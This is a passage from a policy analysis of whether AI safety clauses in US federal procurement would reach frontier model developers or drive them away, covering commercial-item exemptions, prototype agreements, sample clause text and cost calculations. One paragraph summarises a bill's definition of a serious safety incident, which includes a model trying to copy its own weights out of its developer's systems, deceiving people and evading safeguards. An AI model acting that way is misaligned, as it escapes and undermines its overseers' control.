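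Interviews like these can identify what bothers companies, but they are a poor way to measure how much each problem matters. GAO chose the 12 companies partly by how much business they had with the department, and did not compare their answers with those of similar companies that sold to the department regularly. The companies also had a reason to complain, because Congress was looking for rules to remove.

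Inside Defense names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Palantir among the 12, and all three have since done business with the government. Palantir and Amazon now supply the platforms through which national security agencies have used Claude. Microsoft received $1.7 billion in obligations under Defense Department other transaction agreements between fiscal 2021 and 2024, according to GAO. Whatever concerns these companies had in 2017 did not outweigh contracts of that size.

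Microsoft's agreements might instead show that companies will work with the government when the FAR's clauses don't apply. An official at the Space Development Agency told GAO that the agency's other transaction agreements were closer to commercial contracts and so lowered the barrier for nontraditional contractors. The Army said that its choice of contract for some later weapons production would depend partly on whether such companies were able and willing to work under the FAR. This is probably the most direct recent evidence that officials take seriously the risk that companies will leave.

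The department's data can't show how often it happens. About 94 percent of the money obligated through these agreements in fiscal 2021 to 2024 went to agreements reported as having significant nontraditional participation, but the department doesn't know how much of that money the nontraditional companies received. The nontraditional category is also broad enough to include Microsoft and the drugmaker AstraZeneca. GAO says only that flexible terms "may help" attract companies that would otherwise not contract with the department. Ten of the 18 weapon efforts GAO examined had moved or planned to move to ordinary FAR contracts for further development and production, partly because officials wanted more protection and a clearer view of costs.

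### The nearest thing to a causal test

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studies a related question with a much stronger research design. It examines an Air Force program that funds research by small businesses. From 2018 the Air Force ran conventional competitions, which specified the technology it wanted, alongside open ones, which let companies propose their own ideas.

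Companies that win research awards are often better than those that lose, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefit of winning. To avoid this, Howell and colleagues used administrative data from 2003 to 2019 to compare companies that ranked just above and just below the cutoff for an award in the same competition, according to an earlier draft of their paper. Such companies should be very similar on average, so the award is the likely cause of any later difference between them.

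Open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of the companies' technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology and made companies more likely to stay locked into the program. Howell and colleagues also present evidence that openness itself helps, beyond attracting different companies.

The two kinds of competition differed in who chose the problem to solve, not in which clauses the winner had to sign, so this result doesn't show that the government does better when it imposes fewer requirements on suppliers. The companies near the cutoff had all applied, so comparing them can't show how many others the terms had put off. They were also small businesses, for which an award could be an important source of money, whereas a frontier developer has plenty of other customers.

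An agency could test a clause directly by adding it to a random half of a group of similar solicitations and comparing the number of offers, the prices and the quality of the suppliers. GSA could run a weaker version of this test by adding its language-model clause to some categories of the Schedule before others.

The Air Force study may still be relevant to how an agency writes a safety condition. If companies do better work when they can propose their own solutions, a clause that lets a developer choose how to show that its model is safe might get better results than one that prescribes each test. This is speculative, because the developer could also choose an easy test.

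### A requirement added on its own

The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program is a closer parallel to a single new safety clause. Defense contractors already had to follow up to 110 security requirements to protect sensitive information. The program also requires them to prove that they comply, through a self-assessment or an outside assessment, depending on how sensitive the information is.

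Companies objected to the cost, especially small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defense industry. The department estimated that assessments under the simplified version it announced in 2021 would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The department is phasing the program in over three years from November 2025, so it is too soon to count the companies that have left because of it.

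The higher figure could matter a great deal to a machine shop with one defense contract, but a company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about a minute. Evidence about small manufacturers therefore can't be applied directly to companies of this size, even though a frontier developer's safety tests would cost far more than a cybersecurity assessment and the estimates exclude the cost of fixing the problems an assessment finds.

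The program also shows that a supplier who dislikes a clause can accept it and keep the business without fully complying. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that companies were not consistently following the security rules already in their contracts, which is why the department added certification. For AI safety, partial compliance may be a more realistic danger than exit, because an agency would notice if a developer withdrew its model but might not notice if the developer skipped a difficult test.

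Requirements for outside assessment may also keep suppliers away if there are too few assessors. As of December 2025, 92 outside organizations were authorized to assess an industry of about 200,000 companies, though many of those companies won't need an outside assessment. GAO criticized the department for not planning for a shortage of assessors and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program. People who can competently test a frontier model for biological weapons risks are probably much scarcer than cybersecurity assessors, so a clause that required independent tests could keep a willing developer out of government work because nobody was available to do them.

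### What suppliers have accepted

Section 889 is a harder case for the view that suppliers leave easily, because Part B covers equipment that a company uses anywhere in its business, and the FAR Council expected it to cost billions of dollars. How many companies left because of it is hard to tell, since Part B took effect in August 2020, during the pandemic, and a fall in the number of contractors around that time could have several causes.

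All four frontier developers that signed prototype agreements in 2025 did so after the Defense Department had made the Part B clause a standard term of such agreements. A broad condition on a company's own conduct therefore doesn't necessarily drive developers away. Their signing is weaker evidence about expensive conditions, because American AI companies probably had little Huawei equipment to replace.

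In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude to agencies at the same price, and Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents. These prices wouldn't cover the cost of reviewing the paperwork, so the companies must have expected some other benefit, such as getting government employees used to their products before charging more.

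A company that sells at a loss to get into a market will probably accept some unusual terms too. But these were introductory offers, made more than a year before GSA's language-model clause took effect, so they don't show how the companies would react to a safety condition. A developer that had won few users could also withdraw from such a deal and lose almost nothing.

### What a developer would give up by leaving

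Anthropic's 2025 prototype agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that the company's annual revenue run rate (its recent revenue projected over a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The calculation is short:

$100 million ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.15 percent.

At that rate the company takes in $100 million in about 13 and a half hours. The real share is probably smaller. If the department obligated only about $2 million to Anthropic over the two years, the amount it had obligated to OpenAI by March 2026, the share would be roughly 0.0015 percent.

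A developer this large could therefore give up the agreement without much financial harm, so the government can't put much pressure on it by threatening to take the money away. Even so, a cheap clause wouldn't necessarily make the developer leave, because a developer considering only money should leave when the clause costs more than the profit on the sales it applies to. Suppose the developer keeps 40 cents of each dollar after paying to run the model. An agreement worth $100 million a year would earn it $40 million, so an extra $2 million safety report wouldn't be a reason to quit. If the agreement brought in only $1 million a year, the same report would cost five times the profit. The cost at which a developer would leave depends on the size of its government business, which may be tiny even when the company is huge.

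A condition on the developer's whole business could cost it more than the agreement brings in. Suppose a clause made the developer hold back every new model until the government had tested it, and the delay reduced the developer's total revenue by 2 percent for one month. It would lose about $108 million, more than the agreement could bring in over a year. A company thinking only of revenue would refuse. Part B of Section 889 also applied to a contractor's whole business, but complying with it didn't delay anyone's main product.

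These calculations leave out most of what a developer probably wants from the work, such as military briefings, defense test data and the chance of a much larger production award. Other customers may also take government use as a sign that a product is secure. These benefits raise the cost a developer would tolerate, and so does the fear of being shut out of defense contractors' work, which happened to Anthropic after its refusal. But turning down military work can also improve a developer's reputation with some employees and customers.

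### Many clauses and one more

Most arguments for the exemptions concern the total burden of government rules. Even if that burden has driven away hundreds of companies, adding one more clause might not drive away any more.

Suppose a software company expects to gain $1 million from government sales, and complying with the existing clauses costs it $600,000. A new clause that costs $50,000 won't change its decision to sell to the government. But it would make a second company leave if that company expects the same gain and already spends $970,000 on compliance. The effect of the clause therefore depends on how many companies have compliance costs within $50,000 of their expected gain. Neither an estimate of the total burden, such as the 18 percent figure, nor a count of clauses shows how many there are.

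The cost of a new clause also depends on what the company already has in place. The first demanding clause may require a company to hire a lawyer and set up a compliance office, which can then handle later clauses for much less. But if a new clause requires skills the office doesn't have, such as evaluating a model for dangerous abilities, the company has to pay new setup costs. A frontier developer that already evaluates its models would be able to comply with the same clause fairly cheaply.

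Because there are so few frontier developers, what a clause requires of them is a better guide to how they would respond than an average across thousands of suppliers. A duty to keep an existing safety framework public would cost them almost nothing, and a developer would be very unlikely to stop selling to the government over it. Confidential reporting of test results would be more sensitive but probably tolerable. A government veto over releases could make a developer leave, for reasons largely unrelated to compliance costs. Anthropic, for example, refused the Defense Department's "any lawful use" term even though accepting it would have cost little.

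Complaints are a poor guide to what suppliers will do, because they cost little and sometimes work, as they did with GSA's language-model clause.

Companies between the government and the model's developer may be more likely to leave. Suppose a safety clause applied to the consultancy that processes farm loans, and the developer wouldn't give it the promises it needed. The consultancy could give up its government work if it had plenty of private clients, but if it depended on the Agriculture Department, it might sign anyway and hope nobody checked.

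## Would a safety clause in the FAR reach the purchases that matter?

A modest safety clause probably wouldn't drive frontier developers away, but it also wouldn't bind them unless it was in the right contracts. Here is a short sample that covers a published framework, testing and incident reporting:

> (a) The Contractor may supply a frontier model, or use one to perform this contract, only if the model's developer:
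>
> (1) publishes a framework for managing severe risks and keeps it public;
>
> (2) had the model tested for dangerous abilities before releasing it; and
>
> (3) has agreed to report serious safety incidents to the Government within 72 hours, wherever they happen.
>
> (b) The Contractor must include this clause in any subcontract under which another company supplies a frontier model.

Paragraph (a) restricts which models a contractor may supply or use, much as Part A of Section 889 restricts telecommunications equipment. A reseller could check the first two conditions by reading what the developer has published, but it would need a promise from the developer for the third.

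The clause also has to define a serious safety incident. The definition in Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, goes well beyond data breaches and includes a model's attempt to copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. It also includes deceptive behavior, evasion of safeguards and abilities related to chemical or biological weapons, if they pose a significant risk and the Defense Department didn't already know about them.

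Suppose the FAR Council adopts the sample clause on its own judgment and tells contracting officers to use it in "contracts for AI systems or services". The instruction doesn't mention commercial purchases.

### Eight purchases under a FAR rule alone

The results below follow the deviation text, which most contracting officers now use.

| Purchase | Does the contract contain the clause? | Deciding rule |
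|---|---|---|
| Schedule order for a developer's chat service | No | Commercial contracts may contain only listed clauses, unless the agency approves a deviation |
| Model bought through a cloud reseller | No | The limit on clauses covers the reseller's contract, so the reseller has nothing to pass on |
| Subscriptions on a government charge card | No | Micro-purchases need no written clauses |
| Assistant inside an office suite | No | The limit on clauses covers the whole suite |
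| Government-specific model bought under Part 12 | No | Using Part 12 brings in the limit, even if officials only treat the model as commercial |
| Prototype agreement | No | The FAR doesn't govern other transaction agreements |
| Follow-on production | Only in a noncommercial contract | The Defense Department may choose a contract or another other transaction agreement |
| Integrator's own use of a model | Only in a noncommercial contract | The limit depends on whether the agency is buying a commercial service |

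In the two conditional cases, the clause may still not reach the developer. A production contract with a frontier developer would probably be commercial, because the department may treat almost anything it buys from a nontraditional contractor as commercial. An integrator such as the farm-loan consultancy might have a noncommercial contract containing the clause but no way to bind the developer, because the integrator's ordinary company account with the developer may not count as a subcontract.

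The FAR Council could improve several of these results by adding a line for the clause to the commercial tables. Under the September proposal, the Council would instead say in the clause's instructions that commercial contracts may include it. But an agency could still waive the clause on the grounds that it is unusual in the market.

GSA could also act alone on Schedule orders. According to Legal 500, it plans to add its language-model clause to the Schedule through an update called Solicitation Refresh 34. It could add a safety clause the same way.

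Resellers would have more reason to object than developers. Legal 500 warns that GSA's existing clause may make contractors responsible for another company's model even when they don't control it. The sample clause would create a similar risk, since a reseller could be in breach if the developer took its framework down.

The office suite might also fall outside a clause that covers "AI systems", because a contracting officer could reasonably decide that a word processor with an assistant isn't one. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced in October, would stop agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models. A safety clause that similarly covered software that "relies on" a frontier model would more clearly include the suite.

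### Five ways to write the condition

The FAR Council and Congress have at least five options:

1. **A FAR rule alone.** The Council adopts the sample clause without a statute and doesn't mention commercial purchases.
2. **A FAR rule with written determinations.** Congress passes a testing law that is silent on commercial purchases. The Council and the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy then determine in writing that it should cover them, as they did for Section 889, and the Council lists the clause for commercial use.
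3. **A statute that names the commercial exemptions.** Congress makes that decision itself.
4. **A statute or spending limit that also names other transactions.** The condition covers the Defense Department's prototype and production agreements too.
5. **An eligibility rule for the company.** Agencies may deal only with companies that meet the safety conditions throughout their business.

In the table below, the second and third options cover only contracts. The eligibility rule covers every kind of agreement and overrides the commercial exemptions but, like Part B of Section 889, it applies only to the company that signs.

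| Purchase | FAR rule alone | With determinations | Names commercial exemptions | Also names other transactions | Eligibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule chat service | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud reseller | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the reseller signs |
| Card subscriptions | No | Only as a ban on the buyer | Only as a ban on the buyer | Only as a ban on the buyer | Only as a ban on the buyer |
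| Office suite | No | If embedded models count | If embedded models count | If embedded models count | Only if the suite's seller develops the model |
| Government-specific model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prototype agreement | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-on production | Only in a noncommercial contract | Only in a contract | Only in a contract | Yes | Yes |
| Integrator's own use | Only in a noncommercial contract | Binds the integrator only | Binds the integrator only | Binds the integrator only | No, the integrator signs |

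Written determinations and a statute that names the exemptions produce the same results, but the statute is harder to undo.

A ban on the buyer would bar officials from using a government card to buy an untested model. It could enforce the conditions on frameworks and testing, but not the one on incidents, because the developer of a model bought by subscription this way has made no commitments to the government.

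Binding only the integrator still has some value. If a developer withdrew its framework, the consultancy would have to switch to another model or stop using AI for the farm loans. Losing one consultancy's account would hardly matter to a large developer, but losing the business of all federal contractors might.

Counting the "yes" entries is a poor way to choose between the options, because some purchases matter much more than others. One prototype agreement can lead to department-wide use of a model, including on classified networks, while a thousand card purchases may give only a few thousand employees access to it. The wording on other transactions therefore matters most to anyone mainly worried about military use. Someone who wants to influence how developers test their public models might get more from the Schedule.

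### Naming the commercial exemptions

Congress has already used the kind of wording the third option needs, in a law requiring the Defense Department to buy certain specialty metals from American sources. Under the U.S. Code, that law "applies to acquisitions of commercial products, notwithstanding sections 1906 and 1907 of title 41".

Copying the whole provision would be a mistake, because the next paragraph exempts most off-the-shelf items. A safety law with the same exception might not cover the office suite or perhaps the standard version of a chat assistant. It would still cover a version the developer modified for the government, unless another exception applied.

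A similar law on food and clothing names only section 1906 and, in the 2018 edition of the U.S. Code, exempts purchases up to the simplified acquisition threshold. The same exception in a safety law would exclude most card purchases and many small subscription orders.

Naming only one section can also lead to disputes over whether a law covers off-the-shelf products. In a 2007 rule notice on the metals law, three commenters argued that the law had to cover these products because it named the exemption for commercial items, which include off-the-shelf products. The current metals law avoids the question by naming both sections, and an AI law should do the same.

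A law that applied only to the Defense Department would have to cite 10 U.S.C. 3452. But the guarantee in that section doesn't mention the department's separate list for off-the-shelf items, so the drafters should say expressly that the law covers those items too.

### Naming other transactions

Gillibrand's bill has the broadest wording for the fourth option. It would cover any "contract, task order, delivery order, or other agreement" for supplying an AI model to the Defense Department. It would also cover agreements for hosting, fine-tuning or integrating a model, so it could apply to cloud companies and consultancies as well as developers.

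"Other agreement" should include a prototype agreement. A lawyer might still argue that the phrase covers only agreements similar to the contracts and orders listed before it. Naming 10 U.S.C. 4021 and 4022, the statutes that authorize other transactions, would remove the doubt.

The bill has other limits as a template for a safety law. The Secretary of Defense would decide which models count as frontier models, so a Secretary who opposed the law could leave some out. The bill also requires the department to test high-consequence uses, such as targeting, before putting them into operation. These tests would be valuable, but a developer could still release a model to the public without testing it for dangerous abilities.

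A spending limit could achieve much the same result by forbidding agencies to spend money on an untested model. Appropriations law covers prototype agreements, so the limit would apply to them unless its wording restricted it to contracts. One existing limit, on companies that fail to report on the veterans they employ, is fairly close to a safety reporting condition, but it concerns "contracts", and the government's page of *Inapplicable Laws* lists it as not applying to commercial purchases.

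To avoid both problems, Congress would have to refer to money spent to "obtain or use" a model and name the commercial exemptions. If Congress put the limit in an annual appropriations act, it would probably have to renew the limit every year.

### Testing the company instead of the purchase

The commercial exemptions can cover an eligibility rule, even though such a rule is about the seller rather than the product. For example, the same list of *Inapplicable Laws* includes a law that denies contracts to colleges that obstruct military recruiters or officer training on campus. Congress would therefore have to name the exemptions even if it wrote its condition about the seller.

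The closest current proposal for AI is S. 5601, which Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks introduced on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover a company that has or is seeking at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, counting its affiliates, or use a model from a company that did.

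Covered companies would have to report their security policies when they bid and certify them again at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk. The bill mainly concerns insider threats, theft and tampering, so it would need further duties on testing and published frameworks to match the sample clause.

The $100 million test could also miss the agreements that inspired it. OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement would pass if Congress counted its ceiling, but would fall far short if Congress counted only the money the department had committed by March 2026. The drafters should also say whether "contracts" include other transactions.

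The second test partly covers integrators, because a company can qualify by using another company's model. But it would exclude the farm-loan consultancy, which works for a civilian agency, and most small defense firms. Even a large integrator might only have to report its own security policies, which would contain little information about how the developer tested the model.

The duties a clause imposes matter more than how it defines the contractors it covers. Representative Ronny Jackson's House amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill also uses the term "covered artificial intelligence contractor" and has no dollar threshold. But the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) provides only for voluntary guidance, and states that contractors don't have to adopt any of it.

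### Could one sales channel change what developers do everywhere?

A safety clause may have a larger effect than the eight purchases suggest. Developers sell much the same model to everyone, so a condition on one sales channel they need could change their conduct toward all their customers. If a developer tests a model before release to keep its Schedule contract, the Army and the public get the tested model too, even if the Army's agreement has no safety clause.

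This argument is strongest when a developer can't easily limit its compliance to one customer. A public framework is available to everyone, and one set of tests can cover a model that the developer sells through several channels. Incident reporting is easier to limit, so the sample clause covers incidents "wherever they happen".

A developer interested only in profit would comply across its business if the cost of doing so (*C*) were lower than both the cost of making and maintaining a separate compliant product (*S*) and the profit from the sales that require the clause (*P*).

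Suppose testing every new model costs a developer $10 million a year, a separate government product costs $25 million, and the covered sales earn $40 million. The developer earns most by testing every model. If the clause also delays releases and raises the first cost, *C*, to $30 million, the separate product becomes cheaper. If the covered sales earn only $1 million, the developer is better off giving up those sales.

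Defense requirements may spread to other customers. In *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the AI security standards that Congress ordered in section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act to affect the general market, and thinks they may become industry standards. This is a forecast about security rules that the department still had to write, so it isn't strong evidence about safety tests.

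Congress can also change a procurement law to suit commercial production, as it did with the specialty metals law. The Congressional Research Service report *The Specialty Metal Clause* describes how Congress relaxed that law so that companies could make commercial and defense goods on the same production line without tracing small amounts of metal. AI developers would probably ask for a similar change if a safety clause interfered with their main products.

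A developer can also give up federal contracts. Anthropic lost most of its defense business rather than drop its two limits on military use. The dispute shows that a developer may value keeping its policies over keeping a government customer. But the Defense Department wanted looser limits, so the dispute doesn't show how a company with weak safety practices would respond to a demand to strengthen them. Giving up contracts can be hard to reverse. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the company's designation as a national security risk.

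A developer could also sell to the government through a separate subsidiary, or sell it a separate model. Under an eligibility rule, a subsidiary with a clean record could comply even if its parent did not. The sample clause is harder to avoid this way because it applies to the model's developer, whoever sells the model. The developer could still test only a government-specific version and not its public model. Congress could discourage this by requiring tests of any earlier model that the government version was made from.

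Waivers may be the most serious problem. Only a few companies make frontier models, so an agency that depends on one of them will be reluctant to enforce a ban. In the first example, the developer has $40 million at stake. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waiver, its expected loss from refusing to comply is (1 − 0.8) × $40 million = $8 million. Testing would cost $10 million, so the developer should wait for the waiver. A waiver that lasted only a few months and required a plan for compliance would be less attractive to it.

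The one-channel argument is therefore fairly convincing for a published framework and for tests that developers mostly already do. It is much weaker for a condition that would delay every release, because the developer would have more reason to build a separate model, seek a waiver or stop selling.

### The case for leaving the exemptions alone

Someone who wants safer AI could still oppose all five options. According to Mondaq's *FY2026 NDAA Aims To Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests*, the Defense Department has struggled to attract commercial suppliers, partly because of compliance costs and partly because it buys differently from the commercial market. Each exception looks small to its sponsor, but if AI safety deserves one, supporters of many other causes can ask for one too, and together their clauses could recreate the burden that Congress meant to remove.

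Congress gave this concern more weight in the fiscal 2026 defense act. The act limited clauses in commercial contracts and subcontracts, and extended the preference for commercial products to contractors choosing their own suppliers. It also ordered the department to review how it buys commercial products and recommend changes to the law. A safety clause would go against this policy less than a year after Congress strengthened it.

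But the law already allows exceptions, and an exception for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon is at least as reasonable as one for titanium. The concern about accumulating clauses applies more to a long, detailed safety clause than to a short one.

A stronger objection is that purchasing is the wrong place for the rule. Even the broadest clause would miss a dangerous model whose developer sold nothing to the government. Laws that regulate developers directly wouldn't have this gap, and Congress is considering several proposals. The FRONTIER Act would require companies training frontier models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

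Anthropic has also been promoting a draft bill, even though the Defense Department no longer buys from it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require testing and independent evaluation, and would let the government ask a judge to stop a release that posed certain imminent risks. CNA also reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A contract clause couldn't have had such a broad effect so quickly.

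The best reply is that a safety condition might pass as part of the annual defense authorization act when a bill regulating the whole industry could not. As of October, Congress hadn't passed a federal AI law, but it normally passes a defense authorization act every year and often includes purchasing rules in it. A purchasing rule is therefore worth considering as a partial measure, though it could also give Congress an excuse to delay the broader law.

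### What agencies could negotiate now

Agencies don't have to wait for any of these drafts. The Defense Department's October 2026 guidance on "unbiased AI" supplied sample contract language without a new FAR clause. Officials may adapt the language to the risk of each purchase and ask about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output may break the rules.

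The department could adapt this process for safety, using a template that asks for the developer's framework and test results and sets a deadline for supplying any missing test. But an executive order supports the existing guidance. Without similar support, a safety template would be easier for a contracting officer to ignore or a supplier to resist.

Agencies could also use the government's voluntary testing program. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An agency choosing between two chat services could rate a developer higher for taking part. The order says that the framework doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, as MeriTalk's report on Gottheimer's bills notes. Rewarding participation through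 ratings fits this limit better than requiring it in a contract.

Negotiation is most promising for three of the eight purchases: government-specific models, prototype agreements and production awards. The buyer is large in these cases, and the two sides usually discuss terms anyway. GSA could also negotiate for every agency that uses the Schedule. A small office buying a few subscriptions on a card has neither the bargaining power nor a contract to put the terms in.

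The practical obstacle is that officials have to want to include safety terms. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) summarizes one provision in the fiscal 2027 defense bills, which would base decisions about prototype projects on performance, speed and how well they match the capabilities the department needs. Another provision would require public reporting of other transactions in the same way as other contracts. If Congress enacted only the first, officials would have little encouragement to ask for safety tests, and the public would still find it hard to learn whether they had asked.
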